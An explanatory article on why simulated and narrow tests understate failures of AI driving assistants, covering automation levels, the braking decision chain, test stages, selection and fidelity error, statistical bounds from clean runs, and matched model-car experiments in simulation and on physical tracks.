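# Why narrow or simulated tests understate the failures of AI driving assistants

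## What driving assistants do and how they are tested

A driving assistant is a system that steers, brakes, accelerates or warns while a human driver remains responsible for the car. Many new cars have several. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when it predicts a collision, often after a warning sound. Lane keeping assistance corrects the steering when the car drifts towards a lane marking. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has chosen and slows the car behind slower traffic. A Level 2 system continuously controls both steering and speed under the driver's constant supervision.

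The term "Level 2" comes from a scale of 0 to 5 maintained by SAE International, an engineering standards body. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an American public-education campaign, reproduces the chart. AEB is Level 0 because it helps only momentarily. Level 1 features support either steering or speed, and Level 2 features support both at once. At all of these levels the human is driving, even with both feet off the pedals. From Level 3 upwards, the car drives while the feature is on. A Level 3 feature can still require the human to take over. A Level 4 feature does not, but it works only under limited conditions, while a Level 5 feature works everywhere. The levels describe how driving is divided between human and car, so a higher level does not mean a safer car. A car can also have features at different levels. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms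 Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) allows crash-avoidance features in vehicles at any level, so AEB can be available while a Level 2 system is steering.

UNECE (2024), the United Nations commission whose vehicle rules apply in Europe and many other countries, requires drivers using Level 2 systems to monitor the road and the system at all times, and leaves responsibility with them throughout. So the driver has to notice whatever the system misses.

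Each assistant also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light its maker designed it for. A few years ago, Level 2 assistants were typically limited to free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather (SAE Update, 2022). Their domains are now starting to include city streets. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Mercedes-Benz would open early access in December 2026 to a "point-to-point" assistant in selected Californian cities.

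Some of the newest assistants build on vision-language models, neural networks that take in images and text and can describe a scene or answer questions about it. A vision-language-action model also outputs a driving path or command. NVIDIA supplies one for cars that it markets as "Level 2++", a label that is not on the SAE scale, and runs it alongside a conventional perception and planning system. Other designs do not control the car. The models in *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (2026) interpret a traffic scene and make recommendations to the driver, and *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) lists perception, monitoring and conversation with passengers among the uses now being studied.

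### One braking decision, from sensor to brakes

A pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van as a car passes at 50 km/h. The same scene could happen in daylight on a dry test track or at night on a street in the rain.

The assistant has little time to stop the car. Suppose the pedestrian walks at 5 km/h and has two metres to cover between the edge of the van and the path of the car. That takes 1.4 seconds, in which the car travels 20 metres. Under full braking, the car needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and g the acceleration of gravity. Euro NCAP, Europe's main consumer programme for rating car safety, requires a track surface with a coefficient of at least 0.9 in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). At 0.9, the car stops in about 11 metres. The remaining 9 metres leave the assistant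 roughly 0.65 seconds to register the pedestrian, compute a response and build up brake pressure. If rain lowers the coefficient to 0.5, an illustrative value, the stopping distance grows to almost 20 metres, which leaves almost no time for these steps. An assistant that performed them as well as on the track would still hit the pedestrian, though at a reduced speed.

The earlier steps, starting with sensing, do not go equally well either. Cameras record light, radar measures distance and speed from radio echoes, and some cars add lidar, which does the same with laser pulses. In both versions the van hides the pedestrian at first. When the pedestrian emerges on the track, the camera records a sharp figure against a plain background. On the wet street, a dark coat may barely stand out from the darkness behind it, headlamps glare off the road, and drops on the windscreen smear the image.

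The next step is detection, in which a neural network marks regions of the image as "pedestrian", "car" or "cyclist" and gives each a confidence score. The software discards candidates that score too low. A pedestrian half hidden by a van can score low even in good light, and so can a person under an umbrella if the training images contained few umbrellas. Engineers use the term "corner case" for a rare object, event or combination of conditions that a system was not prepared for. (Euro NCAP uses it for test runs that are too fast or too risky for its track equipment.) Vision-language models have another weakness at this step. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026), a diagnostic study, tested six open models on driving questions with and without the image, and the models gave confident decisions even without it.

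The prediction step compares successive frames to estimate the pedestrian's speed and direction, because a single detection does not show where the pedestrian is heading. The software can then compute the time to collision, which Euro NCAP defines as the time left before impact if car and target both keep their present speed. Detections that flicker on and off, as they may in rain, make that estimate late or unstable. Prediction is also difficult because people change their minds, and because someone leaning out to look past the van looks much the same in the first few frames as someone about to cross.

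Planning turns the prediction into an action, and the maker has to set a threshold for how sure the system must be before it brakes. A low threshold makes the car brake for people who were going to stop at the kerb anyway. The Automotive Industry Standards Committee's *AIS 185* (2026), the Indian standard for emergency braking, warns against false braking so frequent that drivers switch the system off. A high threshold reduces false braking but delays the response to real danger. The choice makes little difference on a test track, where evidence builds quickly, but at night the same threshold can use up the time left to respond.

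In the last step, control, the software commands the brakes, pressure builds in the hydraulics, and the tyres either grip or slide. At 50 km/h the car travels another 1.4 metres for each tenth of a second of delay in any step. A delay of 0.2 seconds in each of three steps would use up nearly the whole margin on the dry track, although none of the three would look alarming in a test of that step alone.

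A modular system follows this chain, with a separate component for each step. An end-to-end system uses one neural network to map sensor data directly to steering, throttle and brake commands. EV Magazine's *Beijing traffic, zero takeovers* describes one that the Chinese carmaker XPeng sent to its customers' cars in March 2026 to replace separate perception, planning and control modules. Poor light and wet roads can cause errors in this kind of network too, but a tester who sees a late brake command can't look for the cause in a list of detected objects, because the network doesn't produce one.

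### The testing chain

Developers test these systems in stages. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) describes a common industrial practice in which developers train the components on real driving data, evaluate them in simulation, and then move to real vehicles, first on closed tracks and finally on public roads. There are several hybrid stages in between. Most of these stages test the system on scenarios, which describe a road, its conditions, the other road users and how they move over time. For example, a scenario with a pedestrian behind a van in daylight becomes a different scenario if the same movements happen at night in rain.

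| Stage | What is real | What is simulated | The pedestrian is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Sensor data from an earlier drive; the driving software | Usually nothing, but the car cannot respond | A person in a recording |
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Road, traffic, sensor signals, vehicle motion | A computer model |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and some physical parts, such as the control unit | Most or all of the rest | A computer model |
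| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A whole vehicle, with its steering and brakes | Some or all of the surroundings; typically the sensor signals | A computer model |
| Mixed reality | Vehicle, sensors and surroundings | Selected objects | A figure drawn into live sensor data |
| Closed track | Vehicle, sensors, road surface and weather | Nothing by computer; dummies stand in for people | An articulated dummy |
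| Public road | Everything | Nothing | A person |

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) caution that "in-the-loop" labels do not determine which components are real, so readers have to check each experiment.

Replaying a recording is an open-loop test, meaning the system's output does not change what it receives next. For example, a developer might feed an AEB system a video in which a human driver passed the van and swerved. Even if the software issues a brake command at the right instant, the recorded car still swerves. The developer learns whether and when the software detected the pedestrian, but must calculate whether the car would have stopped in time. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions move the vehicle, real or virtual, and so change the next sensor reading. A small steering error can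 then grow over time, as it would on a road.

The choice of test can change the conclusion about the same model. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) disturbed the visual input of driving models in controlled ways and measured the effect in both kinds of test. The models' apparent dependence on the images differed between the two.

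In software-in-the-loop simulation, developers can run the van scenario thousands of times with small changes to the walking speed, the gap and the speed of the car. However, the simulated rain is only as accurate as the models of how drops scatter light and how tyres behave on water. Putting the actual control unit into the loop exposes the software to the limits of the processor that will run it in the car. Vehicle-in-the-loop tests use a real car with real brakes, but the pedestrian is still simulated.

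A vehicle-in-the-loop test must keep the real and simulated worlds aligned. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco did this for a small-scale car in a laboratory. Infrared cameras tracked the car's position 100 times a second, the simulator moved a virtual copy to the same place, and the driving software received the virtual car's view. For mixed reality, they overlaid only the simulated obstacle on the real car's camera image. For depth readings, the software kept the nearer of the real and simulated values at each pixel, so that a virtual obstacle hid the real wall behind it.

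The physics on a closed track is real, but testers choose the conditions for consistency. One Euro NCAP test resembles the van scenario, with a child dummy moving at 5 km/h from behind two parked cars into the path of a car travelling at 10 to 60 km/h. Laboratories run this test by day and by night, but only on a dry track, with no precipitation and more than a kilometre of visibility. Daylight runs also require more than 2,000 lux and no strong shadows from other objects. For rain and fog, Euro NCAP relies on data that manufacturers gather in real driving.

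Public roads have all of this weather, along with people whose behaviour is unscripted, but testers cannot control the conditions. They cannot ask a stranger to step in front of a moving car, and no two drives are the same. Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* gives consistency and comparability as the reasons for testing AEB and lane keeping on a track. Euro NCAP does check speed-limit displays on public roads, over more than 2,000 km in at least three countries, because a track cannot reproduce the variation in signs and road conditions.

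Developers cannot rely on road testing alone. In their survey, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate matches that of human drivers. A software change can then make new evidence necessary. Such driving would also expose other road users to the failures the test is meant to find. A simulator can repeat a dangerous scenario at will, at lower cost and on many computers in parallel. After adjusting the braking threshold, an engineer can rerun the van scenario the same day with every other detail unchanged.

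### When test and road disagree

Simulated testing is convenient, but it introduces a reality gap, the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the same test carried out physically. Part of the gap comes from perception, because artificial sensor signals can be cleaner than real ones or differ from them in other ways. Another part comes from actuation, because the virtual car can respond to braking and steering differently from the physical one. Either can change the assistant's behavior, and experiments on physical vehicles have measured by how much.

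A gap does harm in two directions. False confidence arises when a test reports no failure where the real system would fail. If the simulator draws rain as thin streaks over an otherwise clear picture, the software may detect the virtual pedestrian at once and stop the virtual car, while the camera on the real street delivers a blur and the brakes come on too late. A false alarm is the opposite error, in which a test reports a failure that does not occur in reality. Perhaps the simulated coat has the same flat texture as the simulated van and the detector misses a person whom it would have picked out on any actual street. Engineers may then spend weeks repairing a defect of the simulator. (A car that brakes for no reason is a different problem, for which "needless braking" is the clearer name.)

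Some researchers also use "reality gap" for the question of how likely a tested scenario is to occur in real traffic. This is better treated as a separate problem from how accurately a simulator reproduces the real world, because solving one doesn't solve the other. A simulator could reproduce the wet street perfectly, and testers would still miss the collision if every scenario in the test set took place on a dry afternoon.

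## The arithmetic of rare failures and fixed test sets

Unrepresentative scenarios and unrealistic test conditions both distort the estimate of how often an assistant fails. A short calculation separates the two effects.

Let s stand for a scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van at night in the rain. Its exposure, p_road(s), is its share of real driving situations. Its failure probability, f_road(s), is how often the assistant fails when the scenario occurs. Multiplying the two for each scenario and adding up the results gives the overall failure rate on the road:

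F_road = Σ p_road(s) f_road(s)

A test set has its own mix of scenarios, p_test(s), and under test conditions the system has its own probability of failing each one, f_test(s). The test therefore gives the estimate

F_test = Σ p_test(s) f_test(s)

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses a failure rate of the same form, the probability that a safety measure drops below a threshold in ordinary traffic. The paper rejects trying to prove that a car always drives correctly, because nobody can define "correctly" for every case. For example, a car that runs a red light to avoid a runaway truck breaks a rule but may still be doing the right thing.

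Subtracting the test estimate from the road rate, and adding and subtracting Σ p_test(s) f_road(s) along the way, splits the difference in two:

F_road − F_test = Σ [p_road(s) − p_test(s)] f_road(s) + Σ p_test(s) [f_road(s) − f_test(s)]

The selection error is the sum that compares exposures, and the fidelity error is the one that compares failure probabilities. A positive value of either makes the system look safer than it is.

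### A worked example

Suppose an assistant fails in 1% of ordinary scenarios and 30% of adverse ones, and adverse scenarios make up 5% of driving. On the road it fails in 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45% of scenarios. A perfectly accurate test that contains only ordinary scenarios gives a failure rate of 1%. The 1.45-percentage-point difference is entirely selection error, and adverse scenarios account for 61% of the failures on the road. More runs of the same test would only measure the 1% more precisely.

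If half of the test scenarios are adverse, the test overstates the failure rate, giving 15.5%, far above the road rate. Testers who want to find defects have good reason to build such a test. If they know how often each type of scenario occurs on the road, they can weight the results to match, as in importance sampling. They cannot do this for the test with only ordinary scenarios, because it contains no adverse results to weight.

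The two errors can also cancel. Suppose one fifth of the test scenarios are adverse, but the simulated rain is so mild that the assistant fails only 8.25% of them. The measured failure rate then equals the true rate.

| Test set | Test result | Road rate | Selection error (points) | Fidelity error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenarios only, accurate | 1% | 2.45% | +1.45 | 0 |
| Half adverse, accurate | 15.5% | 2.45% | −13.05 | 0 |
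| One fifth adverse, simulated rain too mild | 2.45% | 2.45% | −4.35 | +4.35 |

A matching total is therefore weak evidence that a test is sound. Even the fidelity error alone can be zero if false confidence in some scenarios offsets false alarms in others. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues cite studies in which offline and online tests disagreed about which inputs cause failures, and an overall rate can hide this.

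The formula above weights differences in exposure by the failure probabilities on the road. It is equally valid to weight them by the failure probabilities in the test and use the road's exposures for the fidelity error. Economists and medical researchers face the same choice when they ask why an average differs between two groups. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) split the gap in death rates between male and female intensive-care patients in 139 subsets of a hospital data set. With linear regression, changing the reference group reversed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets, although only two of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. With the most complex model there were 76 reversals, 19 of them significant. Quintero and colleagues advise reporting both versions.

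For driving tests, the two versions can suggest different repairs. A simulator might make pedestrians stand out so clearly at night that the assistant fails only 0.5% of adverse scenarios. If the test set contains only ordinary scenarios, the formula above attributes the whole 1.45 points to selection, while the alternative version gives a selection error of −0.025 points and a fidelity error of +1.475 points. Both are correct. Adding adverse scenarios in their proper share would close the gap if the tests were run on real roads, but in that simulator it would move the result from 1% to 0.975%, slightly further from the true failure rate.

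Measuring the two errors requires road data. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a prediction model's loss of accuracy in a similar way and point out that failure probabilities are comparable only on cases that both data sets share. A carmaker with simulated snow but no road data from snow cannot calculate the fidelity error for snow. The decomposition can explain a gap between test and road results once someone has road data, but nobody can calculate its size from the test results alone.

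### What a clean test proves

Suppose an assistant passes 20 track runs without a failure. If it fails each run independently with probability f, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting a series of operations without complications.

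For 20 runs the rule gives 15%, and the exact calculation gives 13.9%. Twenty runs without a failure therefore cannot rule out an assistant that fails one time in eight. The assistant in the worked example, which has a true failure rate of 2.45%, would pass all 20 scenarios drawn at random from real traffic 61% of the time.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Twenty clean runs on a dry track in daylight do not rule out the 30% failure rate in adverse scenarios. The rule of three covers only chance, so a tester also has to account for selection and fidelity error.

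*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied the same calculation to miles on public roads. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure, then n miles without a failure give a confidence of C = 1 − Rⁿ that the car is at least that reliable. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fully autonomous car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries and crashes are more common, so the same test would take 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash.

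These are the most favourable cases, because they assume nothing goes wrong. A developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles, to estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%. An 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement over human drivers takes 11 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock note that the method works for any level of automation if the human benchmark changes with it. But the driver catches many of a Level 2 system's mistakes, so miles without a crash put an upper bound on the crash rate of driver and system together and don't show how often the system alone goes wrong. For AEB, most miles contain no emergency, so the relevant sample size is the number of emergencies, which is far smaller than the number of miles.

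### What independence assumes

The calculation assumes that each trial has the same chance of failure and that the result of one trial does not change the odds for the next. Track runs can violate this. If the software always responds in the same way and a laboratory repeats an identical run 20 times, the assistant will pass all 20 or fail all 20. Twenty passes then provide no more evidence than one, for which the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%.

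Failures also cluster on the road. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give the example of a sudden change in driving conditions that leads to a series of mistakes. The car then faces difficult inputs for a while, so a million miles of driving might contain only a handful of separate encounters with heavy snow. Salako and Zhao found that assuming tests are independent can make a safety claim less cautious, though in some situations the claim still holds.

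The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that developers update their cars during road testing and move them to new places, so the failure rate changes while the miles accumulate. They also argue that a developer rarely starts out knowing nothing about a car's safety, and they derive a formula that takes this initial confidence into account. An assessor who is 90% sure that a car is at least a hundred times safer than the human benchmark would need about 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. An assessor who is only 50% sure would need 273 million. They name simulation as one source of this initial confidence, so an error in the simulated tests can carry over into the road assessment.

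### Too many combinations and too few failures

Scenario-based testing is meant to avoid the mileage problem by replacing uneventful driving with selected situations. But testers then face what *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* describes as an explosion in the number of parameter combinations. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) distinguishes a logical scenario, which gives a range for each parameter, from a concrete scenario, which gives each parameter a single value. Only concrete scenarios can be run as tests, and a logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many of them.

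Testing only a few values of each parameter still leaves too many combinations. A tester might describe the pedestrian behind the van by eight parameters, such as the car's speed, the walking speed, the light and the friction of the road. Ten values for each make 100 million combinations, which would take 190 years to run at one minute each. A ninth parameter would multiply that by ten. Liu and Feng (2022) write in the preprint of *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that, in general, a grid needs on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations to describe a function of d variables to within an error ε. Weber, Frerichs and Eberle, engineers at Opel, put the number for one manoeuvre, another car cutting in, at about 8 × 10²³ in their presentation *Which scenarios need to be tested to ensure automated driving safety*.

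Such counts overstate the testing needed if neighbouring scenarios have the same outcome. An assistant that brakes in time at 40 and at 50 km/h will probably do so at 45. But *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) warns that it is generally unclear whether results hold between two similar test points. *Navigating Dimensionality through State Machines in Automotive System Validation* (2024) cites work cautioning that a grid can miss critical scenarios even with fairly small steps.

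Rare failures are hard to sample even when a scenario has few parameters. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) reduced the cut-in manoeuvre to two variables, the distance between the cars and how fast it changes. When the researchers drew 100 simulated scenarios according to their frequency in human driving, hardly any fell in the region where the tested systems crashed.

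Liu and Feng (2024) use "curse of rarity" to describe the combination of very few dangerous situations and a very large number of variables, which leaves most driving data with almost no information about danger. They argue that this matters, rather than the shape of the "long tail" of unusual, very improbable events that engineers often discuss. The problem affects training as well as testing. Common cases can outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. Liu and Feng also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if one training sample in 10^r is critical, the estimate that guides each training step has at least 10^r times the variance of an estimate from the critical samples alone. The problem gets worse as a system becomes safer, because it produces fewer failures to learn from.

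Rarity therefore tends to push the selection error toward understating failures. A rare scenario is likely to be missing from both the training data, which raises f_road, and the test set, which makes p_test zero.

One way to estimate how much data would be enough is to sort scenarios into a finite number of categories. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) did this for recorded motorway traffic in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They treated the categories like coupons that a collector draws at random, and asked how many draws it takes to obtain every kind, including one not yet seen. If a single unseen category makes up one scenario in 10,000, the rule of three in reverse gives about 30,000 recorded scenarios for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. With 100 such categories, a 95% chance of finding them all requires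 about 76,000. Finer categories describe traffic better but require more data, and a single example of a category gives very little information about how often the assistant fails in it.

### Tuning to published test points

So far we have kept the system the same and changed the test, but in practice developers know the official tests and work to pass them. Lowering f in the tested scenarios improves the score, while changes to f in other scenarios don't affect it.

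Some improvements, such as a better camera, help everywhere, but others help only in conditions close to those of the test. A developer could train the detector on the outline of the test dummy, or lower the braking threshold just enough for the car to brake for a child moving at 5 km/h. That adjustment may do nothing for a child running at 8 km/h in front of a different background. It could even do harm if the developer compensates by raising the threshold in other situations to avoid needless braking.

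Suppose the tested scenarios make up 1% of the relevant situations on the road, and the assistant fails 10% of the time in both tested and untested situations. If tuning lowers the failure rate in the tested scenarios to 1% and changes nothing else, the failure rate falls by 9 percentage points on the test but by only 0.09 percentage points on the road.

Something similar can happen without anyone trying to game the test. If a developer puts 50 versions of an assistant through 20 independent runs each, and every version fails 10% of the time, about six will pass every run by luck. The developer can then release one of the six with a clean record, but the rule of three no longer applies, because it assumes that the developer chose the version before seeing the results.

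*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports a possible example of tuning to public tests from outside driving. In the planning track of a 149-team competition for AI agents, average scores were 11.3 points lower on private tests than on public ones. Tuning to the public tests would produce such a drop, but so would harder private tests. Testers can investigate how much carmakers tune to test points by varying one condition at a time on a track.

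### When a ranking is enough

A car buyer comparing two assistants may not need to know their failure rates. If selection error makes every assistant look safer by the same amount, the test will still rank them correctly.

This works whenever one assistant is at least as good as the other in every scenario, because no choice of weights can reverse the order. It also works if the assistant that does better in the tested scenarios tends to do better in the untested ones. Other uses of machine learning provide evidence of this tendency. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that models that do well on ImageNet, a large image-classification test, also tend to do well on other image collections, although their error rates do not carry over reliably. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) found that changing the make-up of two language tests affected rankings less than absolute scores.

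The ranking can reverse when assistants have different strengths. The assistant from the worked example fails 1% of ordinary scenarios and 30% of adverse ones. A rival that fails 1.5% and 10% would rank second on a test with only ordinary scenarios, but it would do better on the road, with a failure rate of 1.93% against 2.45%. The rival is better whenever adverse scenarios make up more than about 2.4% of driving, so it would be the better choice in a rainy region but not in a dry one.

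Such reversals occur in practice. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026), a study of models that interpret images from swallowed cameras, found that rankings carried over to some new data sets better than to others. One model came eighth on the original data and second on another set. For AI agents, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between rankings on different tests, where 1 would mean the same order.

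An inaccurate simulator can also distort a ranking. If it reproduces radar well and cameras badly, it will favour one design over another. Unequal tuning can distort a ranking too, if one manufacturer has worked harder on the published scenarios than its competitors.

Small tests may not produce a meaningful ranking, because many assistants will tie when most pass nearly everything. Distinguishing failure rates of 1% and 1.5% with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes roughly 7,700 independent runs of each assistant. A regulator deciding whether to approve an assistant also needs an estimate of the failure rate itself, since the best of ten assistants may still fail too often.

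## Experiments that run the same test in simulation and on a physical vehicle

Researchers can measure fidelity error by running a scenario in a simulator and then repeating it with a physical vehicle. Because the scenario is the same both times, selection error cannot explain a difference between the results. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco compared four test modes in this way. Each mode replaces a different part of the simulation with its real counterpart, so the comparison also suggests what causes the differences.

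### A model car tested in four ways

The car was built from Donkey Car, an open-source kit for self-driving model cars, and carried a camera and a depth sensor. The researchers built a virtual copy of the car and its indoor tracks and tested two driving systems in software-in-the-loop simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed reality and fully physical driving. The driving software ran on the same desktop computer in every mode, so differences in computing hardware could not affect the comparison.

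The modular system grouped depth readings into obstacles, planned a path around them and steered along it. The end-to-end system used a neural network that received only camera images and had been trained on 50 recorded laps of the real laboratory track, with obstacles in varying places. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

In the easy scenario, both obstacles stood on straight sections where they came into the car's view early. The hard scenario had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. Another scenario used an unfamiliar room with a cluttered background, a different floor colour and narrower lane markings.

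| System and scenario | Failures, physical | Failures, software-in-the-loop | Failures, vehicle-in-the-loop | Failures, mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
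| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |

The easy scenario produced no failures in any mode, so testing only such scenarios would have suggested that simulated results carry over perfectly to the physical vehicle.

In the hard scenario, the modular system completed all eight simulated runs but failed half of its physical runs, hitting an obstacle twice and leaving the track twice. The simulation therefore gave false confidence in this system. It gave false alarms for the end-to-end system, which left the virtual track in all five simulated runs, on average before the halfway point, but completed all five physical runs.

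In the unfamiliar room, the simulator made the opposite error about the end-to-end system. The network left the real track on every run, a little over a third of the way through the lap, but had no trouble in simulation. Over all three scenarios, it failed 5 of 13 simulated runs and 3 of 13 physical runs. Those totals are fairly close, but no scenario caused failures both in simulation and on the real track. An engineer relying on the simulator would have tried to fix the network's behaviour on the laboratory bend and missed the problem in the unfamiliar room.

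### Why the results differed

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing replaces the virtual car of pure simulation with the real one but keeps the artificial sensor signals. The end-to-end system still failed all five hard runs in this setup. It passed all five in mixed reality, where only the obstacles in the camera image were artificial. The false alarms therefore seem to have been caused by the artificial images rather than by errors in the virtual car's motion.

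Measurements of the images support this. Compared with real images of obstacles, fully simulated ones scored 0.21 and mixed-reality ones scored 0.93 on an index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The network had been trained only on real images, so the simulated ones were very different from its training data.

For the unfamiliar room, Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulator did not reproduce the change in surroundings that confused the network. The mixed-reality runs, in which the camera saw the real room, reproduced all three failures. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because it does not account for why the network could drive on artificial images of one room but not the other.

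The researchers could test the modular system's failures more directly with an ablation, an experiment that removes or bypasses one component to see what changes. They bypassed the perception step and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. With this information, the car completed all eight physical runs of the hard scenario, and all eight simulated runs as well. The distance between the real and simulated paths also shrank from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. (This is the Fréchet distance, the shortest lead that would let a person walk one path while a dog walks the other, with neither turning back.)

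The planning and steering software could handle the hard scenario when it knew where the obstacles were. The failures came from the perception software, which had difficulty with obstacles that came into view late. In simulation, the depth readings were clean enough for the same perception software to handle such obstacles.

This car would therefore have passed a simulation that gives the planner a perfect list of objects. Engineers often run such tests because they are fast and isolate mistakes in planning, but the results don't show whether the car will detect the pedestrian behind the van in time. In interviews reported in *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, July 2026), practitioners at nine companies in six countries considered some simulators good enough for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception, because lighting, shadows and sensor effects are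 costly to reproduce.

The virtual car also moved differently from the real one. Given the same throttle commands, it travelled 30% farther, and the radius of its left turns was 45% too small. Its right turns were much more accurate, which suggests that the model did not reproduce an unevenness in the real car's steering. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of these differences, although it overestimated the real braking distance of 18 centimetres by about 5 centimetres.

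These errors in motion did not cause failures in the ablation, where the simulated car passed all its runs, as the real one did. That result applies to a slow car on a dry indoor floor. On a wet street at 50 km/h, a similar percentage error in braking distance could determine whether the car hits the pedestrian.

### How far the model-car results go

The numbers of runs are small. Suppose the modular system had the same chance of failing the hard scenario in simulation as on the real track. With four failures in 16 runs, a split as uneven as 4 to 0 would still occur about 8% of the time. For the end-to-end system in the unfamiliar room, the corresponding figure is 10%. Only the five simulated failures against none in the hard scenario are difficult to explain by chance, at 0.8%. (These figures come from Fisher's exact test, which assumes independent runs.)

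The evidence for false confidence includes more than the counts, because the ablation identified a cause and the mixed-reality runs reproduced the failures in both cases. The modular system's collisions happened at the same place in mixed reality as in the physical runs, although it left the track at slightly different points.

Physical and mixed-reality driving each failed in 4 of 8 runs, but the exact match was partly luck. If the true failure rate were 50% in both modes, the counts would be equal only about 20% of the time. The two vehicle-in-the-loop failures are too few to show whether that mode is better than pure simulation. They also happened at different places from the physical failures, so they would have been a poor guide to what needed fixing.

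Mixed reality also has a reality gap, because virtual objects don't always appear exactly where real ones would. When the researchers placed two obstacles 40 centimetres ahead, one on each side, the virtual and real versions overlapped by 0.75 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. At 160 centimetres the overlap fell to 0.29. Alignment was much better for a single obstacle in the middle of the picture. The pedestrian in the van scenario first appears at the edge of the image, where a virtual pedestrian could be slightly out of place.

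The experiment also leaves out most of what makes real roads difficult. It used one model car on two indoor tracks, with stationary obstacles and no weather. The car lacked the weight and suspension of a full-size vehicle, and the simulator was not fully photorealistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that these choices may have made the gap larger, but they expect similar problems, of a different size, with full-scale vehicles and industrial simulators. The failure rates cannot be applied to a production car, but the broader finding carries over: one simulator can give both false confidence and false alarms, depending on the system and the scenario.

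### Earlier matched experiments

An earlier study, *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), used the same kind of one-sixteenth-scale model car on an 11-metre track without obstacles. Three neural networks had to keep the car on the track. Once each could drive 50 laps without a failure, the researchers altered its camera images while it drove. They used 19 types of image corruption, including blur, noise, fog and changes in brightness, at five levels of strength.

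The researchers ran each of the 285 combinations of network and corruption once in simulation and once physically. In 58% of cases, the failure was equally severe in both or absent from both. The physical result was worse in 27%, and the simulated result was worse in 15%. Of 86 runs that passed in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the real track, even though the researchers had matched the virtual camera and track closely to the real ones.

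They also tried adversarial attacks, in which an attacker adds a faint, calculated pattern to the image to make the network steer the wrong way. Simulation overstated the failures these attacks caused. Of 36 comparisons, 16 were worse in simulation and none were worse on the physical vehicle. This is probably because the attack relies on precise pixel values, which noise and changing light disturb in a real camera image. Whether simulation overstates or understates failures can therefore depend on the type of hazard.

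Stocco and colleagues trained separate copies of each network, one on simulated laps and one on real laps, so some of the disagreement between the two environments may come from differences in training. Lambertenghi and colleagues avoided that problem by using the same network in every mode, which is closer to common industrial practice, but a network trained on real images is at a disadvantage in simulation. Neither design can fully separate the effects of the simulator's accuracy from the effects of training.

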